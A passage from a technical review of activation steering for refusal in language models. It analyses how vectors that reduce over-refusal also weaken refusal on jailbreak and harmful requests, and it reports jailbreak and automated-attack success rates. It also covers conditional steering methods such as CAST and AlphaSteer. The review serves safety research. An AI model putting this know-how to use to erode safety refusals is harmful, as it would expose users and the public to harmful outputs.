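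| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.02 to +0.31 | 0.95, −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92, −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.02 to +0.38 | 0.88, −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60, −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.15 to +0.20 | 0.92, +0.04 for all five | 0.60, −0.16 to −0.10 |

Steering mostly preserved general abilities, except with SSV on Qwen, where MMLU accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.33 and perplexity rose from about 4 to 16. Gemma's GSM8K results are uninformative because the model scored zero even without steering, mainly because it did not follow the required answer format.

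Averaged over all four models, PartialOR gained the most on OR-Bench (0.35) and lost 0.14 on the jailbreak cases. DiffMean gained 0.25 and lost 0.19. SSV lost the least, at 0.12, but did not reduce over-refusal on OR-Bench. PartialOR looks like the best of the five on these figures, although its advantage in robustness is modest.

Goyal and Daumé found a similar weakness outside refusal. They steered models to trust a supplied text over their own memory when the two disagreed. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy by 0.17 to 0.22 on questions with such a conflict and had little effect on questions without a supplied text. But when the text was on the right topic yet irrelevant to the question, accuracy fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25. The steered model relied more on supplied text, whether or not it was relevant.

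### Why adding refused harmful prompts helped so little

Goyal and Daumé repeated the experiment without the harmful prompts in the wanted group, and robustness barely changed. For DiffMean, LinearProbe and ReFT-r1, the average loss on jailbreak cases was 0.17 or 0.18 without those prompts and 0.16 to 0.19 with them.

One reason may be that a fixed vector can't implement a rule such as "answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones", since the software adds the same vector in both cases. Suppose a refusal counts as 1 and an answer as 0. Without the added refusals of harmful prompts, the wanted group averages 0 and the unwanted group averages 1. If those refusals make up a third of the wanted group, its average rises to 1/3 and the gap between the groups shrinks to 2/3. The DiffMean vector then pushes two-thirds as hard towards answering, and a higher steering strength can cancel the difference.

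The extra examples affected SSV differently. They roughly halved its average loss on jailbreak cases, but also eliminated its gain of about 0.30 on OR-Bench. This makes sense because SSV learns only from the wanted responses, and some of these were now refusals.

### How much a simple threshold explains

Steering could reduce safety more on jailbreak cases than on plain requests even if it pushed both equally hard. The following calculation, which is not from Goyal and Daumé's paper, tests this on the published scores.

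We can treat the safety scores as refusal probabilities. We assume that each harmful request gives the model a refusal score, that the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model refuses whenever the score is above zero. If the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B refuses 97% of plain requests, their average score is 1.88. If it refuses 55% of the jailbreak cases, their average is 0.13, barely above the threshold.

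Suppose steering lowers every score by 0.8. The averages become 1.08 and −0.67, and the normal curve gives refusal rates of 86% and 25%, compared with observed safety scores of 0.87 and 0.25 with LinearProbe. A uniform shift therefore reproduces both results, and the loss is larger on jailbreak cases because many of them started close to the threshold.

The same reasoning works less well for the other methods. The next table takes the size of the push from the jailbreak result, and its last two columns compare the prediction for plain requests with what Goyal and Daumé observed.

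| Method | Safety, jailbreak | Implied push | Safety, plain: predicted | Safety, plain: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearProbe | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| DiffMean | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| PartialOR | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| SSV | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

In the last four rows, refusal of plain harmful requests held up better than a uniform push would predict. Chance could account for part of this, because a difference of 0.06 on about 100 requests is only about six responses. The selection rule probably also contributed, because it favoured settings that preserved these refusals.

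The Llama-3.2-3B results support the threshold idea. The model's unsteered safety was nearly the same on plain requests (0.95) and jailbreak cases (0.92), so a uniform push should lower both by about the same amount. LinearProbe lowered each by 0.08. Gemma is a clear counterexample, because all five methods slightly raised its safety on plain requests and lowered it on jailbreak cases, which a uniform push cannot do.

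The calculation assumes a single normal curve, which would fit poorly if some of the 25 jailbreak texts nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail. Averaging over the texts may hide such differences. The safety score also counts harmless non-refusals as safe, so a steered model could score well by answering a harmful request vaguely.

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in general form. If a model refuses when the score $w \cdot h$ is high enough, adding a vector $v$ at strength α changes the score by $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$. Any vector with a negative $w \cdot v$ therefore weakens refusal, whatever its purpose.

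*Steering Externalities* tested vectors computed entirely from harmless data. The vector meant to make models more compliant was built from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. On 400 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, it raised the attack success rate for Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%. A vector meant only to make a model answer in JSON, a structured data format, raised the rate for Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. The version accepted at ICML 2026 extends the finding to vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

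Llama-3-8B's loss on plain requests is much larger than any that Goyal and Daumé found. The studies used different models, test requests and vectors, and Goyal and Daumé chose their settings partly by how well the models kept refusing harmful requests. Their results on plain requests may therefore reflect careful steering, and an operator who tunes a vector only for helpfulness could get considerably worse results.

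Xiong and colleagues also tested an automated attack that rewrites a request in response to the model's answers. It succeeded 77% of the time against unsteered Llama 2 and 95% against the compliance-steered version. The attacker needed no access to the vector or the activations, so keeping a steering vector secret doesn't prevent such attacks.

### Do disguised requests look harmless inside the model?

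Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on activations. They recorded last-token activations for harmless, pseudo-harmful, plain harmful and disguised harmful prompts, then plotted them using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the disguised requests lay much closer to the harmless ones than the plain harmful requests did. A vector that pushes harmless-looking prompts towards an answer would then push disguised requests towards one too.

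This is compatible with the threshold calculation, and would help explain why the disguised requests start so near the threshold. But the plot shows only two components of the layer 20 activations, which have thousands of dimensions. An appendix repeats the plot for other models at the same layer. Goyal and Daumé searched every layer for the best settings, so they may have steered a different layer from the one plotted.

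Two groups of prompts can overlap in a plot and still be easy to separate in the full activation space. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a classifier, trained on compressed activations, that reliably distinguished jailbreak prompts from harmless ones, starting in the early layers. But the jailbreak prompts mostly used recognisable devices such as role-play, so the classifier may have detected the device rather than the harmful request behind it.

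The position of successful jailbreaks can also change with the layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) shows similar plots in which they fall between harmful and harmless requests at layer 5, but among the harmful ones at layer 15. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports another exception in the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the main component separated harmless inputs from all harmful ones, and successful jailbreaks formed a separate region.

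A model may even represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals independently. Some persuasive jailbreaks made the model treat the request as harmless, while others suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. *HARC* (2026) also found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers, most clearly in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and suggests that some jailbreaks may exploit this gap.

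Looking harmless is probably one of several reasons disguised requests are vulnerable to steering. If a request keeps its harmfulness signal but has a weak refusal signal, a vector that weakens refusal a little further could be enough to make the model answer.

### Adding jailbreak prompts to the extraction set

To fix this, Goyal and Daumé suggest including jailbreak prompts when computing the vector or choosing its strength. They did not test this, and they warn that it may not work against new attacks.

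A preliminary experiment by Xiong and colleagues shows that the choice of examples used to compute a vector can matter. When they used a mixture of harmless instructions and harmful prompts, the steered model resisted both plain harmful requests and automated attacks better than with their original compliance vector, and it remained helpful. This is more encouraging than Goyal and Daumé's result with refused harmful prompts, but the original compliance vector had done severe damage, which left more room for improvement.

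Jailbreaks vary, so any sample covers only some of them. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plotted how Llama-3.1-8B represents seven families of jailbreak prompts. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including those from XSTest. A vector adjusted so that the model keeps refusing the families in its extraction set could still make it comply with an unfamiliar one. Dang and colleagues caution that their plots alone can't show whether all the families share a safety direction. If they do, examples from a few families might protect against the rest.

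Lowering the steering strength is safer but reduces over-refusal less, because steering every prompt by the same amount cannot separate disguised harmful requests from pseudo-harmful prompts with similar refusal scores. Conditional methods instead vary the steering from prompt to prompt.

To test the remedy properly, researchers would need to leave whole families of jailbreaks out of both the extraction and validation sets, then measure safety on those families. Holding out only individual prompts would make the test too easy, because a new request in a known disguise is still largely familiar.

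## Whether a steering vector carries over to new prompts, and why it may not

Jailbreak prompts are an extreme distribution shift, but a steering vector also has to work under ordinary changes, such as a new system prompt. Its effect can vary even among prompts similar to those used to derive it. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) was the first broad test of both problems. It used 40 datasets, most of them about an assistant's views and character, such as its politics or its desire for power, and mainly tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. None of the datasets is about refusing harmful requests, so the results apply to refusal only indirectly.

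### How much the effect varied

Each question had two answer options, labelled A and B, one of which matched the behaviour being studied. Tan and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector from the activations for matching and non-matching answers. They multiplied it by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5 and added each result at the last token of each test question. For each value, they recorded the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other answer. They fitted a straight line to the seven results and called its slope the steerability.

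Here is an invented example with three multipliers:

| | −1 | 0 | 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Question 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The average suggests that the vector works, although it pushes the answer to question 2 the wrong way.

Tan and colleagues found this pattern often. Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. Some behaviours barely responded to steering. When Tan and colleagues retested every layer on the worst datasets, the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failures.

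To test new prompts, they added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." The sentence either replaced the system prompt or came before the question. They computed a vector under one version of the prompt and applied it under another. Across datasets, steerability on familiar and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. A vector that worked on familiar prompts therefore usually worked on changed ones, though on average less well. For several behaviours, it largely failed on changed prompts. These correlations compare dataset averages, so they don't show that steering was reliable for any single question.

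Vectors carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The relationship was fairly weak. The rank correlation between the change in behaviour and the share of the effect that carried over was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The relationship is still a concern because people usually steer a model to make it do something it doesn't already do.

On familiar prompts, the order of behaviours from easiest to hardest to steer was much the same in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B, so reliability seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. The Llama result also suggests that a larger model doesn't make steering reliable by itself.

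### Predicting which vectors will work

If the dataset matters most, the model's activations on it might show in advance whether a vector will work. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis that appeared online in February 2026, Braun (2025) tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of the same kind. He measured how closely the activation difference within each pair of examples aligned with the final vector, and how well the two groups separated along that vector. Steering was more reliable when the differences aligned more closely and the groups overlapped less.

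Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets, seven of them about safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The ratio divides the squared length of the difference-in-means vector by the variance of the activations within the two groups, summed over all dimensions. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation in steerability. Controlling for differences between datasets or between layers lowered the correlation only slightly.

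To find out why the ratio predicts successful steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. The ratio was only weakly related to how many other features were active or how much the features overlapped. A high ratio probably predicts successful steering because it indicates that the vector is close to the behaviour's true direction.

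The ratio takes little compute, so it is a sensible check before deploying a vector. But it doesn't guarantee that the vector will still work when the prompts change. Bhattarai and Alhanai split each dataset in half, computed the vector and the ratio on one half, and measured steerability on the other, so the test questions always came from the same dataset as the vector. Like Tan and colleagues, they measured the logits of answer options, not written responses.

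### Accidental features of the extraction set

A difference-in-means vector includes everything that differs on average between the harmful and harmless prompts used to extract it. Suppose an activation has only two features, refusal and phrasing, and the harmful prompts happen to be blunter than the harmless ones. If the two groups differ by 2.0 on refusal and 1.5 on phrasing, the vector is (2.0, 1.5). Its length is 2.5, so the unit vector is (0.8, 0.6), and phrasing accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of its squared length.

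The next table shows how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along this vector when the link between phrasing and harm changes.

| New prompts | Difference in refusal | Difference in phrasing | Distance along the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ones are blunter, as before | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Phrasing has nothing to do with harm | 2.0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Harmful ones are more polite | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.7 |

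The distance shrinks by 36% when phrasing no longer correlates with harm, and by 72% when the correlation reverses. Any method that uses a prompt's position along the vector to decide whether it is harmful will then make more mistakes. A blunt harmless question can score higher than a polite harmful request. For example, a question with 0 on refusal and 3 on phrasing scores 1.8, while a request with 2 on refusal and 0 on phrasing scores 1.6.

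Adding the vector causes a different problem. At a strength of 5, it adds 4 units of refusal and 3 of blunt phrasing on every prompt. If the later layers ignore phrasing, the effect on refusal is only 20% weaker than intended, and raising the strength to 6.25 corrects this. But if a unit of blunt phrasing on some prompts lowers the model's tendency to refuse 1.5 times as much as a unit of refusal raises it, the net effect is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and more strength makes it worse. This could produce negative slopes like those in the test by Tan and colleagues.

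The signal-to-noise ratio would not reveal the contamination. The difference in phrasing increases the vector's squared length from 4 to 6.25, so if the spread within the groups stays the same, the ratio rises by 56% even though the vector is worse. This problem could not occur in the artificial data that Bhattarai and Alhanai generated, because the extra features varied in the same way in both groups.

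Tan and colleagues found accidental features even in carefully balanced data. They balanced how often A and B were the matching answer, and did the same for "Yes" and "No" where those were the options. Steering still worked better when the matching answer was a particular letter or word, and which letter worked better varied by dataset. This effect explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained. Extraction sets for refusal, such as the mixed-source sets that Joad and colleagues used, are often less balanced.

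### Activations outside the trained range

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use a validity-decay model to describe how strong steering pushes activations outside the range that the later layers can handle. They assume that normal activations lie on or near a limited region of the activation space, and that the rest of the network handles an activation less reliably the further it lies from that region. Validity is close to 1 near the region and falls as the steering strength $m$ grows:

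$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Here $m_0$ is the strength at which the steered activation passes closest to the normal region, $L$ sets how far steering can go before validity drops much, and $p$ sets how steeply it drops. Positive and negative steering have separate values of all three.

They then model two results of steering, preference and utility. Preference is the log-odds of an answer that shows the target concept against a matched answer that doesn't. Utility is meant to measure whether the model can still produce a valid answer of either kind.

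$$\text{preference} = (a m + b)\,D(m) + c \qquad\qquad \text{utility} = u\,D(m) + k$$

The constants $a$, $b$, $c$, $u$ and $k$ are fitted to the data, and each equation has its own fitted $D$. In the first equation, more strength adds to preference through $am$ but also lowers $D$. In the second, more strength only lowers $D$.

To see the effect, take $m_0 = 0$, $L = 100$, $p = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, and set $b$ and $c$ to zero:

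| Strength | Validity | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 8.9 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 9.7 |

Raising the strength from 20 to 40 adds only 0.8 to preference but nearly halves validity. Xu and colleagues found curves of roughly this shape in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Preference rose almost linearly, then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and declined on both sides. They got similar curves when they scaled up weight changes from fine-tuning, so the problem isn't specific to steering vectors.

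On average, the equations explained 94% to 99% of the variation in preference and 98% to 99% of the variation in utility, depending on the model and method. The support for the explanation is weaker than these figures suggest, because the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth shapes, and the distance from the normal region is inferred from the curve. Utility is also measured indirectly, from the combined probability of two prepared answers, so a steered model that gave a good answer in different words would score badly. Xu and colleagues tested personality traits, power-seeking and ten other concepts, but not refusal.

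A random vector gives more direct evidence that strong steering can do damage whatever its direction. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026), Mistral-7B solved 64% of GSM8K problems without steering, 14% with a random vector added at a strength of 5, and 15% with the same vector subtracted. The same strength barely changed how the model responded to familiar harmful requests.

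Activations on new prompts may start nearer the edge of the normal region, so a steering strength that is safe on the extraction set could push them outside that region. This follows from the model, but Xu and colleagues did not test it.

### One direction for a complicated behaviour

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Suppose half of the example pairs differ by (1, 0) and the other half by (0, 1). The average difference is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each half, so steering with it works moderately well for both. If the halves instead differ by (1, 0) and (−1, 0.5), the average is (0, 0.25), which is at right angles to the first half and has a similarity of only 0.45 with the second.

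In many of the datasets where steering worked badly, Tan and colleagues found two clusters of questions that responded differently, sometimes in opposite directions. One would expect this if a single label covered two separate behaviours. But accidental features such as the position of the answer can also split questions into clusters, and noisy examples can lower the agreement that Braun measured, so neither result proves that the behaviour needs more than one direction.

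This explanation is less convincing for safety refusals than for refusals that a system prompt requires. Wang and colleagues could control safety refusals with one direction.

### A required strength that varies by input

Prompts start at different distances from the point where the model changes its answer, as the threshold example for jailbreaks showed. Tan and colleagues also found that the same steering vector shifts the logit difference by different amounts on different prompts. Suppose two questions both start with a logit difference of −1.5, so the model prefers the non-matching answer. If the slope is 1.5 for the first question and 0.5 for the second, the model's answer changes at a multiplier of 1 for the first and 3 for the second. If the slope is negative, no positive multiplier will change the answer.

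Any fixed strength will therefore be too weak for some prompts or stronger than necessary for others, and excess strength makes the loss of validity described above more likely. This is one reason to vary the edit by prompt, as conditional methods and null-space steering do. Varying the edit can't help with prompts whose slope is negative unless the method also detects them and reverses the sign.

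### Directions that change with context

The direction that best represents a behaviour may depend on the rest of the prompt. Tan and colleagues computed separate vectors for the same behaviour under different instructions. The more an instruction changed the model's unsteered behaviour, the less similar the vectors were, with a rank correlation of −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. This relationship was much stronger than the one between changed behaviour and lost steering effect.

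This difference in strength suggests that a vector can still work after the ideal direction has moved. Braun's results also support this. He computed vectors for each behaviour with seven types of prompt, and they worked about equally well despite pointing in different directions. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt also tended to be hard to steer with the others. A change in direction therefore suggests that a vector may not carry over, but it doesn't show how much of the effect will be lost.

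### Refusal vectors on unfamiliar prompts

In their main experiment, Kim and Han tested whether a refusal vector would carry over to new prompts and a new model at the same time. Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, so they ran the same 300 reference prompts through every model. They described each refusal vector by its similarity to the activations for those prompts, which gave 300 comparable numbers per model. They averaged these numbers over Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models, then used Mistral-7B's activations for the reference prompts to turn the average into a vector for Mistral. The refusal examples were 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless ones from WildJailbreak, used only for the four source models.

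The table compares this transferred vector with one computed from Mistral itself and with a random vector. Each cell gives two results, the first from subtracting the vector at a strength of 5 and the second from adding it. The figures are the share of responses that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled safe, though Kim and Han call them refusal rates.

| Test prompts | Unsteered | Transferred | Mistral's own | Random |
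|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (familiar) | 81% | 64% / 86% | 58% / 89% | 79% / 82% |
| JailbreakBench | 33% | 22% / 65% | 10% / 54% | 40% / 47% |
| XSTest | 86% | 54% / 100% | 39% / 94% | 86% / 88% |

Adding the transferred vector made Mistral's responses safer on both unfamiliar test sets. It did better there than Mistral's own vector, though slightly worse on familiar prompts. Averaging over several models may cancel features peculiar to one model, which would help a vector carry over.

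The random vector's effect makes the JailbreakBench result less impressive. Adding the random vector raised the share of safe responses by 14 percentage points, and subtracting it also raised the share, by 7 points. A vector that raises the share whether it is added or subtracted probably does so by disturbing the model, since the classifier would count a vague or confused response as safe. The transferred vector raised the share by 18 points more than the random vector did, and Mistral's own vector by only 7 points more. Both margins are imprecise because Kim and Han tested only one random vector.

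The reported effects, which reach 46 points on XSTest, are measured from fully subtracting the vector to fully adding it. Adding the vector accounts for 14 of the 46 points, and the rest comes from subtracting it, which makes the model less safe. XSTest was also not entirely new, because some of the reference prompts came from it, although none exactly matched a test prompt. The results don't include a refusal rate for harmless prompts, so they don't show whether the vector also increased over-refusal.

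In a separate test, Kim and Han trained a classifier on the four source models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it to Mistral. A random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 97% of the time on familiar prompts and on XSTest, but only 70% of the time on JailbreakBench. They attribute part of this drop to harmless JailbreakBench prompts that sound harmful, such as a request for a story whose hero uses heroin. This resembles the two-feature example, in which the groups move closer together when surface features stop matching harm.

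Steering vectors seem to handle changes to the instructions more easily. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) steered three image-reading models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models should have refused the 900 test questions because the images lacked the information needed to answer them, not because the questions were harmful. The researchers computed one vector per model from questions that the model had refused or answered without special instructions. They then applied it at a fixed layer and strength under seven conditions. One had no added instruction, and the other six placed one of three instructions before or after the question: refuse if the image lacks evidence, refuse only unsafe requests, or refuse anything that should not be answered.

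Refusal rose in all 21 combinations of model and condition, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant in 20 of them. The vector caused no refusals of simple requests to describe an image, and accuracy on a general test of image understanding changed by less than half a point. But its effect depended heavily on the instructions. For the larger InternVL3 model, the increase in refusal ranged from 1.1 to 5.9 points. With steering, between 2.0% and 4.9% of the questions went from a refusal to an answer, the opposite of the intended change.

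Suresh and colleagues also tested a random vector and one computed after shuffling the labels of the examples. The real vector increased refusal by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than these controls, but the team made this comparison in only two of the seven conditions. The result is good evidence that a refusal vector can still work when the instructions change but the questions stay similar. But requests to describe an image are very easy to answer, so testing on them shows little about over-refusal on harder questions.

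*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found in one reasoning model that written reasoning can also make a refusal vector less reliable.

### Building the vector from the model's own training data

If the choice of examples causes many of these failures, better examples should help. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) propose taking examples from the model's fine-tuning data. Their method computes an ordinary difference-in-means vector from requests that the data pairs with refusals and those it pairs with helpful answers. This is reasonable because those examples taught the model when to refuse. If they contain accidental features, the model may have learned to rely on the same ones.

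Bodin and colleagues also prove that such a vector gives the shortest route across the boundary between refusal and compliance, but only under two strong assumptions: the activations must form a symmetrical, oval-shaped cloud, and the boundary must cut straight across one of the cloud's main axes. The second assumption fails in the two-feature example, where phrasing varies with refusal but the boundary depends on refusal alone. The proof therefore doesn't cover the contamination that makes the choice of examples matter so much.

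The idea was tested on Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data is public, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a control. Both models were fine-tuned from the same base model. Seven datasets each supplied 128 refusals and 128 helpful answers, and none of these datasets is known to have been used to fine-tune Llama. The score is the share of prompts for which a vector could change the response, averaged over two tasks: making the model answer harmful requests and making it refuse harmless ones.

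| Source of the vector | In Tülu's fine-tuning data? | Tülu | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Bodin and colleagues conclude that data from Tülu's own training gives stronger steering than outside data. The best vector came from that data, and the three such vectors average 0.957 on Tülu, compared with 0.891 for the four from outside data. But the vector from HH-RLHF, an outside dataset, beat two of those three, and most of the difference in averages comes from another outside dataset, Do-Not-Answer, without which the outside average is 0.945.

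The results on Llama, the control model, are a bigger problem for the remedy. The same three datasets also did better there, averaging 0.911 against 0.821 for the others, so their advantage was larger on the model not known to have trained on them. Llama's developers haven't published its fine-tuning data, so some overlap is possible, but a simpler explanation is that these datasets provide good examples for any similar model. The two CoCoNot vectors give the closest comparison, since both come from the same collection and only one set of examples was in Tülu's training data. They scored almost the same on Tülu, with the vector from the examples left out of training doing marginally better.

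The score also measures how strongly a vector can change a model's behavior, not whether it does so on the right prompts. A vector would get a perfect score if it made the model refuse every harmless question when added and answer every harmful request when subtracted. Bodin and colleagues tried many strengths and counted a prompt as changed if any of them worked, so the results don't show how well a single fixed strength would work.

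Because most developers don't publish their fine-tuning data, Bodin and colleagues also tried to identify likely training examples without access to it, using scores such as the probability the model assigns to a response. On Tülu, the highest-scoring examples gave better vectors than the lowest-scoring ones, but only about as good as those from a random selection of the same size. On Llama, the highest-scoring examples gave worse vectors than a random selection.

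## Steering only some inputs: conditional and learned interventions

Researchers can add the refusal vector only when a prompt is harmful, instead of improving the vector itself. An operator could then steer strongly without causing over-refusal or damaging other abilities, if the method can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. AdaCD's switch makes a similar choice using the model's output probabilities, while the methods below use its activations.

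### Conditional Activation Steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduce CAST, a method that adds a refusal vector $v$ to the activations only when a prompt passes a test. The test uses a condition vector $c$, which represents a class of prompts such as harmful ones. To compute $c$, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction from Alpaca. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the direction along which the two groups varied most.

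When a new prompt arrives, CAST works as follows:

1. At one chosen layer, measure the cosine similarity between the activation $h$ and its projection onto $c$, which is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$.
2. Compare the similarity with a threshold θ.
3. If the test passes, add $\alpha v$ at the steering layers for the rest of the response. Otherwise, change nothing.

$$h' = h + f\,\alpha v, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \operatorname{sim}(h, \operatorname{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

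This similarity is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between $h$ and $c$, apart from an extra non-linear step that Lee and colleagues apply to the projection. An activation that points directly away from $c$ therefore scores the same as one that points along it. In some layers harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones, so the test there has to be "less than θ". A search over layers, thresholds and both versions of the test finds the combination that best separates the training prompts. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, CAST added the refusal vector when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

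Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions. These are the results for three of their models:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, an unsteered Llama-3.1-8B refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. CAST therefore gave weakly trained models about the same refusal behaviour as a model with extensive safety training. However, the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless training prompts. They were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, so the test gives little evidence of how CAST handles pseudo-harmful prompts.

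A second experiment shows that the condition is less reliable when the categories it must separate are similar. Lee and colleagues reversed the test so that a model would answer only one category of prompt and refuse everything else. This also worked on four categories absent from the training data, including gambling and malware. But it worked better when the permitted category was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, because hate speech is less similar to the other categories. Pseudo-harmful prompts are written to resemble harmful ones, so they should be especially hard for such a test.

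### AlphaSteer: computing the edit from the activation

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced both the fixed vector and the threshold with a matrix Δ, which computes the edit from the activation:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

Here λ is the steering strength. Δh is meant to be almost zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones.

The first requirement limits which matrices are allowed. If the columns of $H_b$ are the activations of harmless prompts, then $\Delta H_b = 0$ means that every row of Δ is at right angles to every harmless activation. The directions with this property form the null space of $H_b$. To find them, Sheng and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how much the harmless activations use that direction. They collect the eigenvectors with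 an eigenvalue of zero in a matrix $\hat U$ and form

$$P = \hat U \hat U^\top$$

Multiplying an activation by $P$ removes its components along directions used by harmless prompts, so $P H_b = 0$. Any matrix of the form $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ therefore meets the first requirement.

To meet the second, they choose $\tilde\Delta$ by regularised least squares on the activations of harmful prompts, $H_m$:

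$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\; \lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R \rVert^2 + a\,\lVert \tilde\Delta P \rVert^2$$

Every column of $R$ is the same refusal vector $r$. The second term discourages large entries in the matrix, and $a$ sets how strongly. The problem has a closed-form solution, so fitting Δ requires no gradient-based training.

The zero in the first requirement is only approximate in practice. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, and Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the harmless activations probably have some component in every direction. They treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, which leaves a small edit on harmless prompts.

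The solution is also simpler than a full matrix suggests. Because all the columns of $R$ are the same, the published formula reduces to $\Delta = r w^\top$ for a single vector $w$, and the update becomes

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(w \cdot h)\,r$$

AlphaSteer is therefore activation addition with a strength that varies by prompt. At each layer it always pushes along $r$, and the score $w \cdot h$ determines how far. Fitting makes this score close to 0 for the harmless training prompts and close to 1 for the harmful ones.

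### A three-dimensional example

Suppose the harmless training prompts use only the first two axes, with activations such as (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The null space is then the third axis, and $P$ keeps only the third number. Harmful training prompts, such as (2, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 1), all have 1.0 on that axis, so $P$ turns each of them into (0, 0, 1). If $r$ is (3, 0, 4) and we ignore the penalty on large entries, the fitted matrix is

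$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The next table applies it to familiar and unfamiliar prompts with λ = 1.

| Prompt | Activation | Edit | Share of $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmless | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0% |
| Familiar harmful | (2, 2, 1) | (3, 0, 4) | 100% |
| New kind of harmless | (1, 2, 0.5) | (1.5, 0, 2) | 50% |
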